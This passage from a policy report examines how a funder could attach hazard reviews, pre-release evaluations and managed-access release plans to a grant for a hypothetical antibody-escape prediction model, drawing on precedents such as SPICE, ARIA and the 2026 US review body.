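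The case in the last row is easier to overlook. The funder ends the project because the model predicts binding strength poorly, but the model still ranks changes well enough to be hazardous. The laboratory now has a trained model and no further funding, and it naturally wants to show something for its work. If the hazard milestone applies only to projects that reach month 33, the laboratory could post the weights without any evaluation. The duty not to release an untested model should therefore cover every model trained under the award, including those from projects the funder has stopped.

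The funder also needs different rules for changing the technical target and the hazard criterion. If the technical target proves unrealistic, the program manager and the laboratory can reasonably agree to lower it, as ARPA-E's directors and teams often do. They should not be able to change the hazard criterion without the consent of whoever makes the hazard decision, because both may want the model released.

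An earlier test would give the funder more leverage. If the laboratory starts with one family of viruses and plans to add others after month 18, the funder could treat the expansion as a second phase and require a hazard evaluation of the smaller model first, while half of the $3 million is still unspent. However, the smaller model may perform much worse on unfamiliar viruses than the final one, so passing at month 18 could justify more training but not the release of the final model.

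## The second review: who judges the hazard, and by what standard

In the hypothetical antibody grant, someone outside the program decides the hazard milestone. The terms of a real award would have to specify who the reviewer is, what triggers the review, what standard applies and how long it can take. British and European funders have run reviews of this kind for other research, and US agencies have orders to set up a new body to review potentially dangerous biology.

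### What the clause has to settle

The trigger is the event that starts the second review. A date is the easiest trigger to write down, but by month 33 the laboratory may have nothing ready to test, or may already have sent an early version to collaborators. A trigger based on changes in the training data or model scale gives earlier warning. It would cover a team that stops training from scratch and adapts a larger published model instead, as long as the team reports the change. The U.S. government policy of July 2026 sets similar duties for laboratory work, where researchers must tell the agency if their aims or key personnel change and have 24 hours to report work that may have become dangerous gain-of-function research.

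A worrying test result is the most relevant trigger, but only if the laboratory runs the test. A request to release the weights avoids this problem, although it comes when the laboratory has spent nearly all the money. The invented grant could combine it with an earlier trigger:

| Element | Term for the invented grant |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The laboratory wants to share the weights outside the project, add a virus family that the proposal left out, or build on another group's model |
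| Reviewers | Three people named in the award, none from the laboratory or the funder's program staff |
| Standard | Rank correlation below 0.6 on unfamiliar viruses, as measured by outside testers |
| Deadline | 30 days after the reviewers receive the test results |
| Outcomes | Approval, approval after changes, managed access only, or no sharing |
| Appeal | One appeal, on a factual error or new evidence, to people who took no part in the first decision |

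If the laboratory only wants to change its training data, the reviewers decide whether the new training can go ahead. The decision on release comes after the model is finished.

The clause also has to specify what happens if the reviewers miss their deadline. Automatic approval could release a dangerous model just because the panel was overworked, but automatic refusal would let the funder block publication forever by never convening the panel. A reasonable compromise is to keep the weights private and make the funder pay the team's costs while the team waits. The grant spends about $83,000 a month on average, so a three-month delay could cost the funder up to $250,000.

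### The balloon that never flew

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a British project that studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could reflect enough sunlight to cool the planet. Three research councils funded it in 2010. Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the team also wanted to fly a tethered balloon one kilometer up, pump a few dozen liters of water to it through a hose, and see how the balloon and hose moved.

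The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council withheld the money for this test until the team passed a "stage gate," or go/no-go point. Parkhill and Pidgeon report that peer reviewers had recommended the arrangement. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre said that the decision to use a gate was made when SPICE was set up.

The judges were an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, someone from civil society and two social scientists. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten describe the five criteria the judges used in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013). The team had to show that it had managed the risks and would comply with regulations. It also had to explain the project's purpose clearly, describe possible future uses and keep them under review, and find out what the public and other interested groups thought.

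When the panel met in June 2011, it was satisfied on safety and regulation but wanted more work on the other criteria. The council postponed the test that September. In May 2012 the team called it off, citing a patent application involving people connected with the project and the lack of rules for geoengineering experiments. The rest of the research continued.

*Governing science and technology responsibly*, a case study that a university submitted to the UK's national research assessment (REF), credits the framework behind the gate with the withdrawal. That probably overstates the framework's role, since the patent was not among the five criteria. But the gate kept the balloon on the ground while the dispute developed.

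A review limited to physical safety would have allowed the SPICE balloon test. Scientists and outside observers largely agreed that the test was not very risky, and almost everyone in a public engagement study was willing to let it proceed, though very few were comfortable with the technology it might lead to. The funder reviewing the antibody model can use a narrower standard than SPICE's, because the funder's main worry is what people could do with the released file.

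### Outdoor experiments at ARIA

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) now funds a much larger climate-cooling program, worth £56.8 million. *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026), a progress report by the program's director, says ARIA announced 22 projects in spring 2025. Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, runs one that is developing drones to fly through volcanic eruptions. *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science office, says the program will support five small outdoor experiments.

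ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* sets limits on these experiments before any committee reviews them. Their effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and the teams cannot release toxic materials. Published model weights could never meet the first condition, so a funder of biological models cannot rely on such a limit to make a mistaken approval harmless.

The second review begins when a team needs money to carry out an outdoor experiment, after ARIA has paid for planning and public engagement. An oversight committee of outside experts examines the plans. ARIA's *Programme oversight and governance* (2025) gives the committee four criteria: the experiment's scientific value, how well its design reduces risk, the involvement of local people, and the attention to wider effects on society. ARIA chooses the members and pays them £575 a day, whatever they recommend.

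The committee's first case was a project to thicken Arctic sea ice by pumping seawater onto it. One of the two submissions is dated November 14, 2025. On December 9 the Exploring Climate Cooling Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval on the condition that ARIA confirm the experiment complied with all relevant laws, including Indigenous rights, and that the teams continue to engage with local communities. The committee said that checking legal compliance was not its job and that it had trusted the teams to supply complete and accurate information. A hazard panel should not trust a laboratory's own test results in the same way.

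ARIA's chief executive, who makes the final decision, approved the money nine days later. In his letter, *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025), he ordered an independent assessment of legal compliance. If the assessment showed a serious shortfall, staff would review the experiments but would not have to stop them.

The chief executive also softened one of the committee's suggestions. The committee had asked ARIA to try its best to get consent from two larger Inuit organizations, and to consider postponing the work if they had not consented by the start date. He told staff to make every effort to consult the organizations before the experiments began, and to work towards their consent over time. He was satisfied that the two communities where the work would take place had already consented.

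ARIA publishes both letters, so anyone can see this difference, and it promises to explain any decision that departs from the committee's advice. Committee members may also criticize the decision publicly. That gives them some influence even though they cannot block an experiment.

By April 10, 2026, the Arctic fieldwork was under way, and ARIA was supporting a team on the Great Barrier Reef that was continuing earlier cloud-brightening work. Symes reported that the other three outdoor projects were still looking for sites. The program was still running on November 19, when ARIA published *Who decides?* (2026), an article about its governance research. The committee has shown that it can review a small experiment quickly, but its published record on the ice project doesn't show how it would handle a team with strong results and a dangerous plan.

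### Conditional ethics clearance in Europe

The European Union's research program, Horizon Europe, does most of its ethics review before it signs a grant. Selection for funding triggers the review. Applicants first complete a checklist, which now has an entry for AI and asks about potential misuse of results. According to the European Commission's guidance, two outside ethics experts then screen the proposal and send serious or complex cases for a fuller assessment.

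The experts can clear the project with or without conditions. The Commission writes any conditions into the grant agreement, and researchers may have to meet them before signing or at a set time afterwards. The experts can also call for an ethics check during the project, which is the closest European equivalent to a re-review.

Conditional clearance used to be routine. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) studied two major parts of the previous EU program: the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships and training networks, and the European Research Council's grants. Of 8,482 proposals selected for funding, 4,936 (58 percent) received conditional clearance. More than 99 percent of the requirements for the fellowships and training networks fell due after the researchers had signed the grant agreement, compared with 26 percent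 for European Research Council grants.

Conditional clearance is much rarer now. The European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2023), a presentation by the Commission's ethics staff, reports that 10.19 percent of signed projects had conditional clearance and 89.71 percent had full clearance. The old and new figures cover different sets of projects, but a rule change probably explains much of the drop. Under the old program, the experts wrote requirements for ordinary ethics issues. Under Horizon Europe, they mostly flag such issues for the researchers to handle, and reserve specific requirements for serious or complex cases.

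This suggests that a funder can attach later requirements to thousands of awards without halting research. It is weaker evidence about hazard gates, because experts most often raised issues about human participants, personal data, animals and work outside the EU. A researcher can usually resolve these with a permit or a better consent form, but neither can remove a hazard that comes from a model's high accuracy.

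The study also found that the experts had identified more than twice as many ethics issues in the conditionally cleared proposals as the applicants had. The gap would be smaller across all proposals, since Buljan and colleagues left out those that the experts had cleared without conditions. Even so, it is a good reason for funders to use triggers for a second review that don't depend on a laboratory's own sense of danger.

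### The new US review body

The July 2026 US policy on high-risk life sciences research calls for a single independent third-party review body to serve every federal funding agency. Its members must include experts in microbiology, biosafety, biosecurity, cybersecurity, medicine, ethics, law enforcement and several other fields. They must have no conflicts of interest, and the body must provide their names. AI is not on the list, although the body can add other relevant fields.

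The body reviews work with biological agents that could turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function research. It examines a risk assessment and a plan for avoiding prohibited work, then makes a recommendation to the funding agency. Under the policy, it should finish within 90 days of receiving the materials, "to the extent practicable." An expedited review must take no more than 30 days, but agency leaders can request one only if the expected benefits exceed the risks and the research either responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security.

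The agencies had until October 18, 2026, to establish the body. On August 12, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), written for FASEB, a federation of biology societies, reported that they had not yet done so. Research that NIH had earlier flagged as potentially dangerous gain-of-function work remained suspended until the agencies finished their guidance and review arrangements. Harvard Medical School still listed NIH's requirements as pending in mid-November, but that doesn't show whether the body had begun work. A funder should confirm that the body has members and a charter before naming it in an award.

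This body would consider the invented grant only if the funder chose to ask for its opinion, because the laboratory will train a model and handle no biological agents. The policy sets out no procedure for a federal funder to ask, and a private foundation would find it even harder, since the body advises federal agencies. Either funder would also need to ask a different question, because the body normally decides whether an experiment counts as gain-of-function research.

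### Choosing the reviewers for the antibody model

Four kinds of reviewer could plausibly judge the finished model. The speeds in the table are rough estimates, except for the government body's target.

| Reviewer | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program manager | Knows the project well but may know little about misuse | Weak, because the manager wants the program to succeed | Days |
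| University committee | Knows biology and laboratory safety but may never have tested an AI model | Limited, because members work for the university that will publish the model | Weeks, depending on when it meets |
| Independent panel | The funder can choose people who suit this model | Fairly strong, although the funder picks and pays them | About a month |
| Government body | Broad, with access to intelligence agencies | Strong toward the laboratory but less so toward the government | 90 days or longer |

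Program managers who follow projects closely, as DARPA's do, are the obvious people to notice that a trigger has occurred, even if someone else judges the hazard.

A university committee would be more useful for checking, after the decision, that the laboratory is keeping the weights secure than for making the decision itself. It would be a convenient choice for both, because many universities will soon have one. Under the July policy, universities with federal life sciences funding have until January 16, 2027, to create a review committee with at least five members who know the relevant science. Members can't have conflicts of interest with the research they review. But the committee must also write the risk assessment with the lead researcher, and people who have helped to write the case for a project would find it hard to reject it.

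The government body can draw on information that no university or foundation has, because law enforcement and intelligence agencies will be able to contribute to its assessments. It might know, for example, that a particular group was trying to obtain such a model. Its main disadvantage for the invented grant is the length of its review. If testing finishes in month 33, a 90-day review would last until the award ends in month 36, leaving no funded time for an appeal or a second test.

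An independent panel is probably the best choice for this grant. One member should understand how viruses escape antibodies, another should have experience testing AI models, and the third should know how people might misuse the results. At ARIA's daily rate, three members working four days each would cost £6,900, which is little compared with a $3 million award. Recruiting them may be harder than paying them, because the US fusion program had trouble finding reviewers without conflicts of interest, and there may be even fewer people who can judge an antibody model. The funder should recruit the panel before the award begins, when nobody has a result to defend, and name substitutes in case a member later joins a competing project.

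Copying ARIA's openness would also need some care. If a published letter explained that a model is unusually good at finding changes that defeat antibodies, a thief would know which laboratory to target. The panel could publish its decision and general reasons but keep the scores confidential, as the US body must do with sensitive information in its annual reports.

The funder also has to decide whether the panel's decision is binding. The ARIA committee and the new US body can only advise. For the invented grant, a panel decision should probably bind the funder when it restricts release. Otherwise, the program staff who wanted an impressive open model could still try to persuade the funder to overrule the panel.

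### Can the funder move the standard?

A second review lets the funder change its mind after the laboratory has done the work. Suppose the antibody model scores 0.5, under the limit of 0.6. The reviewers may still decide that 0.5 is too high, perhaps because the funder has a new director or an unrelated outbreak has made everyone nervous. The laboratory cannot recover the three years it spent on the model. Researchers who know about NIH's broad termination clause may well expect such a reversal.

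The precedents don't entirely dispel the worry. SPICE ended partly because of a patent that its gate had not covered. ARIA reserves the right to update its rules and has done so. Under the August 2025 rules, the committee could refuse funding on its own the first time a team applied, but it then had to consider a revised plan and make a recommendation. The current rules describe only recommendations, so the committee seems to have lost the power to refuse. ARIA also revised its rules in November 2025, the month given on the Arctic submission. There is no sign that this harmed the team, and the sentence on legal compliance that the committee quoted from the new version was already in the old one.

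A funder can fix the review criteria when it makes the award, but this keeps the standard from shifting only if the criteria are specific. ARIA published its basic review process in 2024, before it announced the projects, and an award can also state that the version in force at signing applies to the whole project. But all four of ARIA's criteria depend on whether something is "sufficient," and reviewers can raise their standard for what is sufficient without changing the wording.

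A numerical standard is harder to reinterpret than a verbal one, but whoever chooses the test can still change the result. The same antibody model might score 0.5 on one set of unfamiliar viruses and 0.7 on another. The award therefore has to specify who picks the viruses, how they pick them, and what score is acceptable. It should also require the test data to be set aside before training ends.

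Three years is also a long time to fix a standard in a field that changes quickly. If another group openly publishes a model that scores 0.75, keeping a model that scores 0.65 private protects very little, so the award should allow the panel to relax the limit. The opposite case is harder, because researchers might show in year two that a score of 0.5 is enough to pick out dangerous changes, and a funder that had promised never to tighten the limit would still have to allow the release of a model that scored between 0.5 and the limit.

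The award could let the panel lower the limit only in response to scientific evidence that appeared after signing, and require written reasons that the laboratory could appeal. A change of director or of political priorities would not count as evidence. If the panel lowered the limit, the funder would pay for managed access so that the laboratory could still share its work. The laboratory would still bear some risk, but it would know what kind of event could change the rules before it accepted the money.

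## Required hazard evaluation before release

A hazard evaluation tests a trained model for capabilities that could help someone cause serious biological harm. The panel in the antibody grant cannot decide whether the laboratory may share its model until someone has done this evaluation. If an award requires a hazard evaluation, the laboratory must complete it before giving the model to anyone outside the project.

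An evaluation can test a model alone, a complete system that includes the model, the safeguards, or how much access to AI improves people's performance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) draws these distinctions in an overview of its work on biological evaluations, and adds that none of these tests directly measures biological risk. Risk also depends on who wants to cause harm and what skills and materials they have. For a model with open weights, the funder mainly needs a test of the model itself, because anyone who downloads it can run it without the rest of the laboratory's system.

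A contract clause has to settle seven things:

| The clause must specify | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Which models it covers | The laboratory tests its main model and posts a different one |
| Which capabilities the testers look for | The testers measure whatever is easiest |
| Who tests | The laboratory grades its own work |
| At what stage | The testers examine an early version, and the released version is more capable |
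| What result blocks release | The funder picks a limit after seeing the score |
| Who pays | The laboratory buys the cheapest test it can find |
| Who sees the results | A thief learns which model to steal, or nobody outside the laboratory learns of a bad result |

### The 2024 proposal for compulsory tests

In *AI and biosecurity* (August 2024), Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues called on governments to require evaluations of some biological models. Many developers had already promised to test their models before release, but Bloomfield and colleagues thought voluntary promises would not be enough, because academics face pressure to publish quickly, model developers often lack biosecurity expertise, and no standard evaluation method existed. They wanted a US federal agency to have the authority to order an independent evaluation and impose safety measures if necessary.

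The rule would cover only two kinds of model. The first is trained on very large amounts of biological data with enormous computing power, for example more than 10²⁶ operations. The second is trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that are not widely accessible, such as new data linking viral genetic sequences to traits that matter for pandemic spread. Bloomfield and colleagues feared that controlling a much wider range of AI research would do more harm than good.

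The antibody model would fall far below the computing threshold. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera (2025) reports that even AlphaFold3, a leading model for predicting protein structures, took only 1.38 × 10²³ operations to train. RFdiffusion took 2.14 × 10²⁰, roughly 640 times fewer. Rivera suggests that RFdiffusion's ability to design new proteins could be more hazardous than the ability to predict structures, and concludes that computing power is a poor proxy for risk.

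The data criterion suits the antibody grant better, since the laboratory might train its model on binding measurements that nobody else has. But a funder can read each proposal and decide whether that award needs the clause, so it does not need a general definition of an advanced biological model. The clause binds only the funder's own grantees, however. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted evaluations regardless of who paid for the model, partly because companies build some of the leading ones.

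Bloomfield and colleagues proposed testing whether a model could plausibly make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, or better able to evade immunity and medical countermeasures. Creating a dangerous pathogen to test this could cause an accident, so they suggested proxy tests, which are harmless tasks that require a similar ability. For example, testers could check whether an AI-run robot can make a benign pathogen unaided, with a threshold for the share of steps it automates. Officials would set the thresholds in advance and decide on restrictions with a presumption in favor of openness. The researchers did not expect the models of the time to pose a substantial risk by these measures.

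In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, published the following year, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues set out in more detail what to test for. They took the categories of laboratory research that US policy already treated as potentially dangerous and gave examples of matching AI capabilities. They preferred this approach to a list of pathogens, which is easy to follow but cannot anticipate new threats. They also gave priority to pandemic-scale harm, because agents that do not spread between hosts are self-limiting.

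For the antibody grant, their approach means asking how well the model predicts immune escape in general, rather than whether its training data include a listed virus. Immune evasion is also the least speculative category, since it contained their only example that researchers had fully realized and validated.

### What testers can measure now

When Pannu and colleagues wrote, no outside group had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) did much to fill that gap with BioRiskEval, a set of three tests. They applied the tests to Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data.

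| Capability | What the test measures | Size of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence modelling | How well the model predicts the genetic sequences of viruses that infect people | 10,247,388 sequences |
| Mutation effects | How well it ranks the effects of changes to viral proteins | 156,178 changes from 16 sets of laboratory measurements |
| Virulence | How well information inside the model predicts how lethal a virus is in mice | 369 measurements for one type of virus |

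The test of mutation effects uses rank correlation, like the hazard milestone in the antibody grant. Evo 2's best average correlation was about 0.16. Scale AI, which took part in the research, rounds this to 0.2 and calls it far too low for reliable malicious use. The antibody grant's limit of 0.6 looks lenient by comparison, but a specialized model should do better on its own task than a general one. An average can obscure a high score on one virus, so the testers should report each virus separately.

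The virulence result shows why testers need a control. Evo 2 reached a correlation of 0.46, which was 77 percent higher than the best score (about 0.26) from a text model with no training on genetic sequences. A funder that saw a score of 0.26 on its own might think it had found a hazard. Wei and colleagues also found that a large improvement in sequence modelling only slightly improved virulence prediction, so testers can't safely use one as a stand-in for the other.

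The study covered one model and did not test other potentially harmful capabilities, such as generating viral proteins. Wei and colleagues said that their findings did not directly show a real-world threat. But the results suggest that knowledge that data filtering is meant to remove may persist or return with later training, so a model that passes a hazard evaluation at release could fail a later one.

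A cheaper approach is to assess a model from published papers and expert opinion. Smith, Rose and colleagues argue for this in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK think tank. They consider it an effective and feasible alternative to testing the models directly.

CLTR and RAND Europe used this approach to build the Global Risk Index. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation by a RAND Europe researcher, reports that the team found 1,131 biological tools in eight categories and scored 57 of the most advanced. The scores reflect each tool's potential for misuse, maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools rated red, for high concern, 15 rated amber, for case-by-case follow-up, and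 29 that needed no immediate action. More than 60 percent of the red tools were open source.

A red rating is a reason to test a tool more thoroughly, and Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment. The index would be useful if the antibody team decided to adapt someone else's model. But Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in their student project, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, that the index does not disclose which finalist tools it covers, so the funder might have to ask RAND. A bigger problem is that the method depends on literature, and there will be almost none on the antibody model when the panel has to decide, because the laboratory will normally publish its paper and the weights together.

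RAND describes existing assessments as "mostly static and descriptive" and is building an observatory to keep them current. It also plans a calculator for developers to assess their own models, but says it will not serve as a safety certificate. A laboratory should not be able to submit a calculator score in place of a test.

Much of the newer work is about general-purpose AI systems that operate biological tools. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) benchmarks how well language models use protein design tools. The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) focuses on tools for biological design and engineering, especially when AI agents use them. An agent could combine the antibody model with several other tools, so testing the model alone may understate what someone could do with it.

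Government institutes appear to have published no comparable scores for specialized biological models in 2026, although they have commissioned evaluations. In February, the European Commission's AI Office chose the nonprofit SecureBio (2026) to develop tests for biological threats under the EU's AI Act. Those tests may never be used on a university's antibody model, because the Act exempts models used only for scientific research.

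### False alarms and misses

Even a good test gives only an estimate, because the antibody model's score will depend partly on which changes the testers choose. If they test only a few, a hazardous model can pass by luck.

A standard approximation gives a sense of how often this would happen. It converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), whose standard error for a rank correlation is about √(1.06/(n − 3)), where n is the number of changes tested. The table applies it to two models whose true scores lie just above and just below the limit of 0.6:

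| Changes tested | Model with a true score of 0.65 passes | Model with a true score of 0.55 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29% | 31% |
| 200 | 13% | 15% |
| 500 | 4% | 5% |

Models further from the limit are much easier to classify. One with a true score of 0.75 would pass only about 3 percent of the time, even with 50 changes.

The calculation assumes that each change provides independent information. But a model may do well on one virus and badly on another, and testing hundreds more changes to the same virus will not reveal this. The testers therefore need several viruses as well as many changes.

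A larger sample also does not fix a poorly chosen test. The harmless viruses in a proxy test may not resemble the dangerous ones closely enough, or the hazard may lie in a capability that nobody measured. Testers with a few weeks may also get less out of a model than someone who has its weights for years. The value of a conditional award depends heavily on the share of hazardous models that the test would catch, but nobody can check that share because there is no public collection of biological models known to be hazardous.

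False alarms are just as hard to count. A model may rank changes well on a computer but be of little use to someone without the laboratory skills to act on the ranking, and the panel would still have to treat its score as a fail.

Most current models might pass the antibody test because they can't extrapolate well to unfamiliar viruses, which is the ability the test measures. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran) lists the inability to extrapolate beyond training data among the field's significant constraints. But a later edition, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), reports steady, incremental progress in biological tools, so a funder should not count on this constraint lasting through a three-year award.

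### Too few people to run the tests

In the forum post *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, Aharony (2026) has the impression that few people have the skills to test biological models for danger, and that most of them are still training in universities or earning large salaries in industry. Aharony invites readers to correct this impression.

SecureBio's many roles also suggest that the pool of testers is small. Besides the European contract, the nonprofit has an earlier award from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also gives technical input to a working group on evaluation practice that NTI runs with Concordia AI, and three of its researchers helped write the BioRiskEval paper.

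Testers who specialize in chatbots cannot simply switch to biological models. Pannu and colleagues point out that testers can give a language model a bank of written questions, but have to give a biological model computational tasks.

Evaluating the antibody model requires less varied expertise than evaluating a general one because its task is narrow, so testers are easier to find. One group could supply binding measurements that the laboratory has never seen, and another could run the model and calculate the score. Neither would need expertise in every kind of biological threat. The funder should still book both groups before the award begins, since a laboratory that finishes in month 33 cannot wait six months for a tester.

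### Testing before there is an agreed pass line

There is no generally accepted passing score for biological models. Wei and colleagues reported scores without saying which would be acceptable, and NTI's working group is still trying to identify best practices for interpreting results. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a 2025 workshop in Paris where about 25 experts discussed risk thresholds and other questions. According to the report, one of the problems was that scientists and policymakers lacked a comprehensive understanding of how capable the most advanced models were.

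A laboratory could reasonably object that a compulsory test without an agreed threshold is arbitrary. Rivera reports that developers tend to regard strict controls as too prescriptive for minimal, poorly defined risks, and thinks detailed work on the threats should come first. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies were often speculative or limited in their methods, and that the literature did not suggest an immediate risk from current tools. That review predates BioRiskEval, but Evo 2's modest scores on the benchmark are weak evidence against the review's findings.

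The objection is a much better argument against blocking a release than against measuring what a model can do. A funder can start by requiring only testing and disclosure, and require a passing result later. The laboratory would have the model tested, send the results to the funder and wait, say, 30 days before publishing the weights. Pannu and colleagues note that even a finding that most models lack the capabilities of concern would be extremely informative. After a dozen such awards, the funder could use the scores to set a limit.

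Disclosure alone is unsuitable for a model that might cause catastrophic harm, because the funder could receive an alarming result and have no power to stop the release.

For a narrow model, the funder may be able to set a defensible limit by comparing the model with public ones. If the best open model scores 0.55 on the same test, a limit of 0.6 allows a small improvement but not a large one. This comparison focuses on the risk the release would add. However, the limit could keep rising if each new model became the baseline for the next, so the funder should also set a fixed ceiling.

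### A draft clause for the antibody grant

The draft below sets a passing threshold for immune evasion, where the test is fairly specific, and requires only disclosure for other capabilities. Its numbers are invented.

> 1. This clause covers every model the Laboratory trains or adapts under this award, including models from work the Funder has stopped.
> 2. The Testers must measure how well the model ranks changes by their effect on antibody binding. They must use at least 500 changes from at least five viruses absent from the training data, and report each virus separately. They must also report any ability to predict transmissibility or virulence.
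> 3. The award names the Testers and a substitute. None of them may be a collaborator or competitor of the Laboratory.
> 4. By month 33, the Laboratory must give the Testers the exact version it intends to share. If the Laboratory trains that version further, the Testers must test it again.
> 5. The Laboratory must not share the weights with anyone outside the project except the Testers until the Panel approves in writing. The Panel must refuse open release if the average rank correlation is 0.6 or higher. If the first score is between 0.55 and 0.65, the Testers must repeat the test with new viruses, and the average of the two scores will decide.
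> 6. If the Testers report an ability to predict transmissibility or virulence, the Panel may delay release by up to 30 days to get advice, but may not refuse release for that reason alone.
> 7. The Funder must pay $100,000 for the completed test, and the cost of any repeat, whatever the result.
> 8. The Testers must send their full report only to the Laboratory's lead researcher, the Panel and one named official at the Funder. The Panel must publish its decision and general reasons.

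A cautious funder would want to change the sixth paragraph most. The funder could let the panel refuse release because the model has an unexpected ability to predict virulence, but the laboratory would then be accepting a limit that nobody has defined. A funder that gives the panel this power should at least say what kind of evidence would justify using it.

The schedule is also tight, because a repeat test could take most of the three months left after month 33. A trial run on the smaller model at month 18 would let the testers fix practical problems early and give the laboratory some idea of how its final model might score. *BioTIER* (2026) mentions a similar approach to evaluating AI models, a framework called "Benchmark Early and Red Team Often" (red teaming means deliberately trying to draw out harmful behavior). The testers should use different viruses in the trial run than in the final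 test, so that the laboratory cannot tune its final model to score just under the limit.

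## Required release plans

A release plan is the grantee's written commitment on who will get the model, in what form, when and with what safeguards. A hazard evaluation gives the funder an estimate of how dangerous the model could be, and the release plan settles in advance most of the question of who may use it. The grantee drafts the plan, and the funder accepts it or asks for changes. Once the funder accepts it, the plan becomes a binding term of the award.

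A grant that requires publication approval forbids the grantee to publish without the funder's consent. Under a release plan, a laboratory that has done what it promised can release its work without asking again. This gives the laboratory more certainty, but the funder can no longer object to something that neither side foresaw. The plan can partly restore that ability by making a release step depend on a test result or a panel's decision.

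The laboratory also has an incentive to write a vague plan. For example, a funder could not check whether the laboratory had kept a promise to "share the model responsibly with the research community."

### What the plan should settle

A plan for the hypothetical antibody grant could look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Form of access | Vetted users query the model through an API. The laboratory publishes the weights only if the panel approves open release. |
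| Users | Researchers who work on vaccines, antibodies or disease surveillance and can show an affiliation. The laboratory answers requests within ten working days. |
| Timing | Nobody outside the project except the testers uses the model before the panel decides. The API opens within 60 days of the decision. |
| Safeguards | The laboratory logs queries, limits their number and follows up unusual patterns. |
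| Custody after the grant | The university keeps the weights on a secure server for five years, under a named official. It then transfers them to a host the funder accepts, or deletes them. |
| A bad test result | At 0.6 or higher, the weights stay private. If the panel forbids all sharing, the laboratory may still publish a paper about its methods. |

Custody of the model weights is easy to neglect because the people who trained the model will probably have left by the time it matters. A postdoctoral researcher who takes a copy to a new job has moved the model beyond the university's control, even if nobody intended to release it. The plan should specify who may hold copies and what happens when someone who has one leaves.

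The plan also has to cover the code and training data, not just the weights. Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in a report for NTI, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, that a technically competent person with a model's code, training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model. Withholding the weights helps only if training is too expensive for most people or some of the data stay private. The antibody model is small, so if the laboratory withheld the weights but posted its code and binding measurements, others could still rebuild the model.

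### Four levels of managed access

Carter and Butchello propose four risk levels for managed access, with stricter checks for people who want the full model than for people who only want to query it.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Covers proteins or genomes from many forms of life, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
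| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity, and probably would not work for other viruses | The same, if they have a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Learns from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on how variants behave | The same, if they have a specific project that needs the tool | The same, if they have a reason to use the tool |

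The developer checks an email address or phone number and an affiliation to confirm that someone is identifiable and legitimate. If the person also needs a reason for access, the developer might arrange a video call or look at a government identity document, and check for publications or other signs of a scientific career. For a specific project, the developer asks for evidence such as grant documents. Companies that sell synthetic DNA already make similar checks, and they go further for their riskiest orders.

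The antibody model would probably fall at level 3 or 4. The gene-therapy example is fairly close, since both concern changes that help a virus escape immunity. Three features can raise a model's level: new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms. If the laboratory makes its own binding measurements on a dangerous virus, level 4 seems right.

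Either level rules out releasing the weights publicly, which is stricter than the antibody grant's own rule, under which the panel may approve open release if the model scores below 0.6 on unfamiliar viruses. A funder can combine the two approaches by treating the level as provisional. Carter and Butchello define the level by the extent to which a tool has capabilities relevant to misuse, and they offer their examples and risk factors for developers who cannot get a full risk assessment. A funder could place the antibody model at level 3 when it signs the award and let the panel lower the level if outside testers find that the model ranks changes poorly.

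Level 2 is harder to defend. Its example seems to fit Evo 2, whose weights anyone can already download. A laboratory with a weaker general model could reasonably ask what an identity check would protect.

The framework's six case studies and 15 further interviews give some idea of the costs. Smaller organizations mentioned cloud hosting, legal fees for licences and staff time to vet users. Interviewees at US national laboratories were confident that they already had the computers, lawyers and procedures. A university laboratory is more like the smaller organizations, and Carter and Butchello doubt that developers with few resources or high staff turnover could keep even simple checks going for years. They recommend that funders offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly. For the antibody grant, the funder should agree to pay for the API's five years before requiring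 it.

Vetting can also exclude legitimate users. Interviewees warned that tests of legitimacy tend to favor established, well-resourced institutions over newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. An API partly makes up for this because using it requires neither powerful computers nor much technical skill. A small public health laboratory might get more from a well-run API than from model weights it cannot run.

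### CEPI's policy and its AI form

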